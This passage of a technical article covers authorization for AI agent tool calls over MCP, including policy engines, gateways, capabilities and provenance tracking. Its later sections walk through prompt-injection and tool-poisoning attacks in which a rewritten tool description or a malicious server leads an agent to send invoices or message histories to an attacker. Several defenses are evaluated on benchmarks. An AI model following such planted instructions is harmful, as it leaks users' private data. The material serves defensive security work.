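Scopes can't easily express the help desk's rule that employees may read the records of customers whose tickets they handle. The company would need a scope for every customer and new tokens whenever a ticket was reassigned. A policy engine suits such rules better because it can look up who is handling which ticket.

Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, a draft standard, describe how to turn a tool call into a question for such an engine. If an employee's agent asks to read customer 4417's record while working on ticket 881, the question has four parts:

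| Part | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The access token |
| Action | `read_customer` | The tool's name |
| Resource | Customer 4417 | The call's arguments |
| Context | The agent's identity, and ticket 881 | The token, and the call's arguments |

The engine permits or denies the call, and the gateway or server enforces the decision. Some calls require two permission checks. To copy a file, for example, the caller needs permission to read the original and to write to the new location.

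How reliable each value is depends on where it comes from. The draft requires the subject to come at least partly from the token, which the model can't change. The ticket number is less reliable because the model writes it. If the policy lets employees see any customer with an open ticket, the engine should look up whether ticket 881 belongs to customer 4417 and to this employee.

The draft also puts the instructions for building the question in the tool's definition, which the server's provider writes. This is fine for a company's own servers, but a careless or dishonest outside provider could leave out the argument that matters, and the company's gateway would then send the engine the wrong question. A gateway meant to protect the company from outside providers should use instructions that the company has written or reviewed.

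### One relation for the list and the call

OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine, has a guide to controlling MCP tools that uses a single relation, `can_call`, for both listing and permission. The engine stores facts about users, groups, roles and tools. For the help desk, they might be:

```
Priya          is a member of   supervisors
supervisors    have the role    refunder
refunder       can_call         issue_refund
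```

The server can ask whether Priya may call `issue_refund`, and the engine follows the chain of facts to "yes". It can also ask for every tool that Priya may call, and use the answer as her tool list. In the notation used earlier:

```
D(p) = { t : can_call(p, t) }

a call to tool t with arguments a runs only if
can_call(p, t) is true now, and p may use t with a
```

This follows the separation rule because the list is derived from the permissions, never the reverse. It also makes some mistakes less likely. For example, when a supervisor moves to another department, an administrator removes her from one group, which changes both the tools she sees and the tools she may call.

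The server still has to check permission again at each call, as the guide recommends, because a stored list can be out of date. OpenFGA can also grant access for a limited time. For example, if a junior employee can issue refunds until 5:00 pm while covering for a supervisor, `can_call` then becomes false, and the server refuses her agent's refunds even if `issue_refund` is still on the stored list.

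The relation `can_call` doesn't cover a call's arguments. In the guide's example, everyone in two departments may call `get_documents`, and a second relation determines who also gets private documents. A help desk would need relations between employees and individual customers, and would have to update them as tickets were reassigned, because the engine will give wrong answers if its facts are out of date.

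### Where should the check happen?

The host, a gateway, the server and the service behind it can all refuse a call, but they have different information:

| Place | What it's good for | How a call could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Asking the user, and controlling local servers | Another program contacts the server directly |
| Gateway | Applying one company policy to many servers | The server also accepts calls that don't come through the gateway |
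| Server | Checking the token, the tool and the arguments together | Someone reaches the underlying service another way |
| Underlying service | Protecting individual records, whichever program asks | The server logs in with one powerful account for everyone |

The server is usually the best place for the main check, since it has the details of what the tool is about to do and every MCP call to the tool must reach it. Tulshibagwale and Olivier allow the client to consult the policy engine first, but not as a replacement for the server's own check, because the server may have no reason to trust the client. They consider it redundant for both the gateway and the server to consult the engine. That is true if every call passes through the gateway, but Obot's flaw, described earlier, shows how easily a company can be wrong about which checks a call passes through.

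A company that uses an outside provider's server can't add checks to the provider's code, so it needs a gateway or a host that enforces the company's rules before the call reaches the server.

The underlying service can provide a strong second check. If the customer database can identify the employee making a request, it can refuse a deletion even when the MCP server fails to. Passing on that identity takes some work, though. MCP forbids a server from forwarding the token it received to another service, because that token was issued for the MCP server alone. The server has to get a separate credential that identifies the employee, and many developers may find it easier to use one administrator account.

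Checks on each call matter more now that MCP has dropped sessions. Drawing on experience building agent systems, Kale (2026) writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that security teams can no longer inspect only the start of a session.

*MCP-DPT* examined where existing defenses apply. Its researchers listed 49 kinds of attack, assigned each to the part of an MCP system that should stop it first, and judged which of them 13 defenses could address. The best results for each part were:

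| Part that should stop the attack | Highest share of attacks that one defense covers |
|---|---|
| Model | 44% |
| Host | 38% |
| Client | 36% |
| Server | 50% |
| Network connection | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% |

These figures show what each defense is designed to address. The researchers didn't run the attacks, so a defense could "cover" an attack and still miss it in practice. Some of the percentages also rest on very few cases. There are only four network attacks, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. According to the text, only one defense covers any of them, but the table lists two others at 25%.

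The host result is more informative, because it covers 13 attacks and no defense handles half of them. One of these attacks gets an agent to use tools or data outside the user's intended limits, and only two defenses address it. The researchers recommend more policy checks and narrower permissions in hosts. They also call the supply chain underdefended, which is harder to reconcile with their finding that one defense covers every attack in that group and another covers 83%. The six parts don't include the underlying service, so the study can't show how much a database's own permissions would help.

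### Deciding from the header

Since July, every tool call sent over the web has had to include the tool's name in a header, as Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) sets out:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

A gateway can refuse this request from a junior employee by reading only the headers. But the server runs the tool named in the message's body. If the header named `search_tickets` and the body named `issue_refund`, the gateway would allow a search and the server would issue a refund. The specification therefore requires any server that reads the body to reject the request if the header and body don't match.

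Headers can also include arguments. A provider can mark an input in the tool's definition, and clients must then copy its value into a header. If the help desk marked the refund amount, in whole cents, its gateway could refuse refunds above $100 without opening the message. A client leaves the header out if the call doesn't include that input, so the gateway needs a rule for missing headers, and the safe one is to refuse the call.

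The gateway relies on the server to do the comparison, but servers that follow older versions of MCP don't have to do it. If a gateway makes decisions based on these headers, the specification recommends that it reject requests from those versions. The Agentic AI Foundation gives a sample rule that accepts only requests marked `2026-07-28`, and suggests companies could instead send older traffic to a gateway that reads the body.

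Many companies will probably need the second option, reading the body, for a while. According to Zuplo, version 2.0.0 of the official TypeScript kit still uses the November 2025 protocol unless a developer switches it to the new one. A gateway that accepted only the new version would reject those clients. Reading the body takes more processing, but it works with old and new clients. It is also the only way to see which tool a call to `invoke_tool` will run.

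### What an identity provider can settle

Large companies often don't want each employee deciding which servers to connect. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins. It works like this:

1. The employee signs in to the host with a company account.
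2. The client asks the identity provider for access to the help desk's server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use that server. If the policy allows it, the client gets a signed statement.
4. The client takes the statement to the server's authorization server and exchanges it for an access token.
5. The client uses the token for its calls.

The employee sees no separate consent screen for each server. When the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced that the extension was stable, they named Okta as the first identity provider to support it. The hosts Claude and VS Code also support it, as do servers from companies such as Asana, Figma and Linear.

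This settles who may connect to which server and through which client, but not whether a particular refund should go through. InfoQ (2026) reports Ehsan Hosseini's argument that companies still need separate enforcement for sensitive actions. Atlassian, which was testing the extension privately, still issues its own tokens with their own scopes after checking the company's statement. At the help desk, the identity provider could let all support staff reach the server, but the server would still have to stop junior employees from issuing refunds.

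The extension also changes who decides whether to grant a missing scope. Clients that use it must not send the user to the server's own authorization page, so the supervisor in the earlier example wouldn't get the usual choice. The documentation tells clients only to handle scope errors "gracefully". The company would presumably have to grant the refund scope through its policy beforehand.

After an administrator revokes an employee's access, an existing token could keep working until it expires, because the client contacts the identity provider to get a token but not before each call. The documentation's claim that revocation takes effect immediately in all clients therefore seems too strong. Short-lived tokens would limit the delay, as would a server that looks up the employee's current permissions at each call.

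### Local servers

Enterprise-Managed Authorization doesn't help with most local servers. It ends with the client receiving an access token, and servers that communicate through stdio aren't supposed to use MCP's token system. These servers can't use scope challenges either. The proposed TypeScript feature ignores stdio connections by design, because they have no HTTP response in which to send a 403.

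A company can still limit what these servers do by controlling which ones the host may start and having the host check each call against company policy before passing it on. It can also give the servers credentials with fewer permissions. If the local help-desk server logs in to the database with an account that can only read tickets, a call to `delete_customer` will fail even if the host and the server both allow it. A separate account for each employee would let the database apply different limits to supervisors and junior staff.

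Restricting the server's credentials works only if it can't find ones that allow more access in the user's files, so the company may also need to run it in a sandbox. The Model Context Protocol's authorization group lists credentials for stdio servers among its topics, but for now each company has to make its own arrangements.

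## Is a permission check enough when the agent has been misled?

A permission check can approve every call an agent makes and still allow a theft, because an attacker may have misled the agent about which calls to make. Microsoft (2026) described how this could happen to a finance team whose agent can read unpaid invoices. Every call in the attack uses a permission the company meant to give.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and reports seeing the techniques used in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents. Its account explains how such a leak works, but it names no victim and gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how often these leaks happen.

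### A leak made of permitted calls

The finance team's agent helps analysts handle suppliers' invoices. It connects to the company's database of approved suppliers, to Outlook, and to an outside provider's MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review. The attack then goes like this:

1. A developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now tells the agent to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud.
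2. The agent starts using the new description without anyone approving it.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent reads the invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details.
4. The server replies that the details are valid, and passes the summary to the attacker.

The analyst sees a normal answer. Both of the agent's calls are in A(*p*), the permitted calls, because the analyst may read invoices and the company has approved the server. The separation rule therefore lets them run.

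A stricter policy on arguments might have helped. If it had allowed the bank-check tool to receive only a supplier's name and account number, a gateway would have refused the call with the summary attached. Microsoft recommends software that scans outgoing calls for sensitive data, and human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent does on its own as well as what it can access.

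Such checks are harder when a tool accepts free text. If the bank-check tool had a field for notes, the summary could go there. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tested permission rules with live models and real MCP servers, also found that a permission for each call can't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

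The agent in this scenario is a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators let it write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

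The compiler had authority from both the operators and the customer, and no way to indicate which authority it was using. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to the system directory, because some people had good reason to send output there. It couldn't keep a list of sensitive files, because someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare gave programs a way to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

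The outside provider in the finance scenario is in the customer's position. It couldn't read the invoices itself, but it could get the agent to read them with the analyst's permissions. An agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was, because it may take directions from any text in its context, while the compiler took a file name from one particular input.

### Should a name come with permission?

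Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass on, and supplying the file's name wouldn't give the compiler access to it.

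*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) turned this into a general principle, "No Designation Without Authority". In a system that follows it, anyone who can refer to a resource can also use it. The paper argues that when names and permissions "take separate paths through a system", recombining them tends to create confused deputies. This is the strongest theoretical challenge to separating discovery from permission, because MCP sends the two separately by design, with names in the tool list and permissions in the access token.

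They also argue for "No Ambient Authority", which requires a program to choose the authority it uses for each action. They compare ambient authority to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. With ordinary keys, a person has to select one, although someone who tries every key until the door opens can still be confused.

The challenge conflicts with the separation rule less than it appears to. A capability is a grant that nobody can forge. Anyone can guess a tool name such as `issue_refund`, so treating the name as a permission would not provide the protection that Miller and colleagues want. An agent could instead discover names freely, while the user or the company grants it capabilities separately. A call would run only if it came with a capability for that tool and that resource, which would keep it within A(*p*).

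Names and permissions would still travel separately in this design, but Miller and colleagues think safe deputies are feasible in a similar case. In SPKI, a system of signed certificates, people can copy the name of a resource without getting permission to use it. For a deputy to be safe there, they say, each certificate has to arrive as part of the request it is meant for, and the program has to keep track of what each certificate is for.

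At the help desk, the host could meet these conditions by tying each capability to a ticket. When the employee opens ticket 881, the host gets a capability to read customer 4417's record for that ticket only. If text planted in the ticket mentions customer 9000, the agent has the customer's name but no capability to read the record. If the employee is also handling a ticket from customer 9000, the host has a capability for that record too, but it must refuse to use it for ticket 881. If the host instead tried all its capabilities until one worked, it would repeat the compiler's mistake.

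The host should also keep capabilities out of the model's context. Critics used to object that capabilities spread uncontrollably, and Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep them separate from ordinary data. A language model's context has no such separation, so if a capability appeared there as a secret string, planted text could get the model to put it in an email. The host can avoid this by storing the capability and showing the model only a label, such as "the customer on this ticket".

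Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes capabilities as the remedy for confused deputies among AI agents. Capabilities would have prevented the loss of Tymshare's bills, but they might not have protected the invoices, because the finance agent would have capabilities to read invoices and check bank details if its normal work required both.

### What capabilities can't prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that this gap is general. Capabilities stop an attacker from telling a deputy which resource to use, as Tymshare's customer did, but not from influencing what the deputy writes to a resource it was always going to use. In one example, a program copies a value from a place the attacker can change to a place the attacker can't. The program already has capabilities for both places, so the attacker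 doesn't need to supply one.

They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, at least one of these is true:

- Nothing the attacker does affects the final value.
- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

Capabilities guarantee this only under restrictions that, according to Rajani and colleagues, make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

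They propose tracking where each value came from, which is called provenance tracking. The system labels every value with the sources that influenced it, and combines the labels when it combines the values:

```
label(result) = the least trusted label among
                everything used to compute the result
```

A program can write a value to a protected location only if the value's label is trusted enough. The full version also tracks values that affected the program's choices, such as which of two branches it took. Rajani and colleagues proved that this version prevents every confused deputy attack in their model without the severe restrictions, though it takes more computation than tracking copied values alone.

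Some influence is legitimate. For example, a customer's code should affect the compiler's bill if longer programs cost more. The developer has to mark such steps as intended, and the guarantee then no longer covers them. Agents need many such exceptions, since a help-desk agent has to act on what customers write.

The proof concerns attackers who change data, while the finance scenario is a theft, but the cause is similar. The agent had every permission it needed, and the attacker influenced what the agent put in a call.

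### Permissions for one task

Giving the agent fewer permissions for each task would reduce what an attacker can do with them. The analyst may read every invoice, but a question about one supplier doesn't require the last 30. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present software that writes a separate policy for each task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules for the tools and arguments that the task needs.
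2. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, a model may propose changes to the rules.
4. An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about formulas, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise it takes effect automatically.

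Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*), so the agent's permissions can shrink without approval, but any expansion requires it.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes rules that would let it read mail and post to Slack, which need approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rule for posting automatically narrows to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox. Sending email would require another expansion of the agent's permissions, which the approver can refuse.

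Progent was tested with GPT-4o on two benchmarks that plant instructions in tool outputs. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and ASB covers ten kinds of agent.

| Benchmark and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defense | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, all changes approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
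| ASB, no defense | 70.3% |
| ASB, all changes approved automatically | 3.9% |

Allowing policy changes worked better than keeping the first policy, even though the software approved every expansion. This is probably because most changes made the rules stricter and only 6% were expansions. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Progent also reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

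The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, which many users lack. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the tool calls a task needs. Progent also doesn't cover false or harmful text in the agent's replies.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that planted text in a tool's result may lead the software to loosen its rules. The solver detects any loosening, but this protects the user only if the approver refuses it.

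Tool poisoning is a more serious problem for Progent, because it treats the list of tools as trusted when it writes the first policy. In the finance scenario, the poisoned description would be on that list. The model might conclude that every bank check requires 30 invoices and write rules that allow it. The solver would not catch this, since it only compares later policies with earlier ones. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools, which suggests a related weakness. Having the company's own staff write the tool descriptions, as suggested earlier, would reduce this risk.

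### Following the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies provenance tracking to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and extends it. In CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts facts from untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

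Suppose a user wants to message Bob, whose address is somewhere in a chat channel. Slightly shortened, the plan in Nikolaou and colleagues' example is:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: ...")
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who plants instructions in the channel can't add a step to this plan, because the planning model never reads the channel. They might still get the second model to return their own address instead of Bob's. The tag on `email` marks its value as coming from untrusted text, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message.

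The same policy would block the message even if the address really were Bob's. To let the user finish the task, the company would have to loosen the policy, get the address from a trusted directory or ask the user to confirm it. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL makes agents worse at completing tasks and requires developers to change the agent's internal design.

CaMeL could have stopped the invoice leak even if the poisoned description had fooled the planning model. That model needs to know what the tools do, so it might well have planned to send the invoice summary to the outside server. But the call would have failed if the company had already tagged the invoices as readable only by finance staff and set up a policy to check those tags. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, the tags describe data and don't grant access.

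*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to the use of Python, even in a restricted form, because features such as variables whose type can change while a program runs make it hard to prove where data can go. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule that something must happen later, such as that a security team must close or escalate every incident ticket. An agent may also do a lot of work before a check fails at the last step.

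CaMeLoT addresses this by checking the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible paths, and a program called a model checker looks for a path that breaks a rule. One of the rules is:

```
AG( call_send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted) )
```

`AG` means "at every step of every path", so the rule forbids any plan that could send money after untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. If the checker finds such a path, the software describes it to the planning model, which tries to write a better plan. At a help desk, a similar rule could require a supervisor's approval before every refund, and the checker would catch a missing approval step before the agent contacted the customer.

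CaMeLoT still relies on CaMeL's checks at each call for facts that aren't known in advance, such as who may read a particular document. It also rejects some safe plans because it assumes that loops could repeat any number of times.

### Limiting what a server can reach

Progent and CaMeL restrict the agent's calls but don't control what a server does after it receives one. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the server instead. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, like the permissions of a phone app. The user then approves the details, such as one folder or web address. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks everything else.

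AgentBound blocked nine of the attacks in its tests. The results for four malicious servers from a public collection show where its protection ends:

| What the server did | Result |
|---|---|
| A maps server contacted an unapproved address | Blocked |
| A weather server contacted an unapproved address | Blocked |
| A clock server's description redirected payments made with another server's tool | Not blocked |
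| A chat server had an SQL injection flaw | Not blocked |

The last two attacks used only access that the servers were supposed to have. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop a poisoned description that changes the arguments of a permitted call. This kind of tool poisoning was the most effective in the 2025 tests described earlier.

Developers may not want to write manifests by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them for 296 popular servers. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but only 21 gave a clear answer. Seventeen accepted the manifest and four rejected it, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. When the researchers checked 48 servers themselves, 96.5% of the entries matched manifests written by people. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop part of a server from working until someone corrected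 the manifest.

In tests, the container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start and less than a millisecond to each operation. The tests didn't compare how many tasks agents completed with and without AgentBound.

In the finance scenario, a container would help only if the company ran the outside provider's server itself. The company could then block the server from contacting anything but the bank database. The agent would still send the invoice summary to the server, but the server couldn't pass it to the attacker's address. If the provider ran the server, the company would have no control over where the summary went.

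A container also wouldn't have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, because that server sent its hidden copies through the email service it was meant to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* makes the same point about sandboxes in general, noting that if a program is allowed to send email, planted instructions can get it to put sensitive data in a plausible message.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

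Willison (2025) warned in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, a combination now called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls the untrusted instructions can tell the agent to find the private data and send it out.

Willison describes a demonstration in which Invariant Labs connected an agent to a WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server offered a tool that looked harmless at first, then changed the tool's definition, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. The host asked the user to approve the call, but the stolen messages were off the edge of the screen. Willison points out that an attacker might not need the malicious server, because the WhatsApp server alone lets an agent read private messages, receive text from other people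 and send messages.

More often, the combination comes from several servers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore treat the risk as a property of the whole session, and say that no tool is safe or dangerous on its own. A help desk might approve these tools one at a time:

| Tool | Gives access to private data | Brings in text from outsiders | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | Yes | Yes, because customers write the tickets | No |
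| `read_customer` | Yes | Possibly, if customers fill in some fields | No |
| Web search | No | Yes | Yes, because an outside company receives the query |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

An agent with only the ticket search and the web search has all three abilities. A reviewer who looked at the web search alone might see little risk, since the tool can't read anything private.

A host can account for this by making permission depend on what has already happened. If *h* is the history of the session, a call *c* would run only if *c* ∈ A(*p*, *h*). The Model Context Protocol maintainers quote one such suggestion, in which the host blocks any action that could send data out, or asks a person first, once the agent has read untrusted content. Under this rule, the agent could search the web at the start of a session but not after reading a ticket.

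Such a host would have to treat tool definitions as untrusted content. In the finance scenario, the planted instruction was in the context before the agent called any tool. A host that checked only tool results would have treated the session as clean when the agent sent the invoices.

At a help desk, the rule would also interrupt almost every task, because the agent's job is to read a customer's message, look up their record and reply. The company could move web search to a separate agent that can't read tickets, but this helps only if the help-desk agent can't put customer data in its requests to that agent.

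A narrower rule would let the agent send a customer's data only to that customer. The agent could tell Maria Lopez about her own order, but it couldn't send her another customer's address or put her name in a web search. To apply this rule, the host must know whose data each piece of text contains, even after the model has summarized or reworded it. CaMeL's tags are designed to track this. MCP has no standard equivalent, although its annotations group has considered whether tool results, as well as definitions, should carry annotations.
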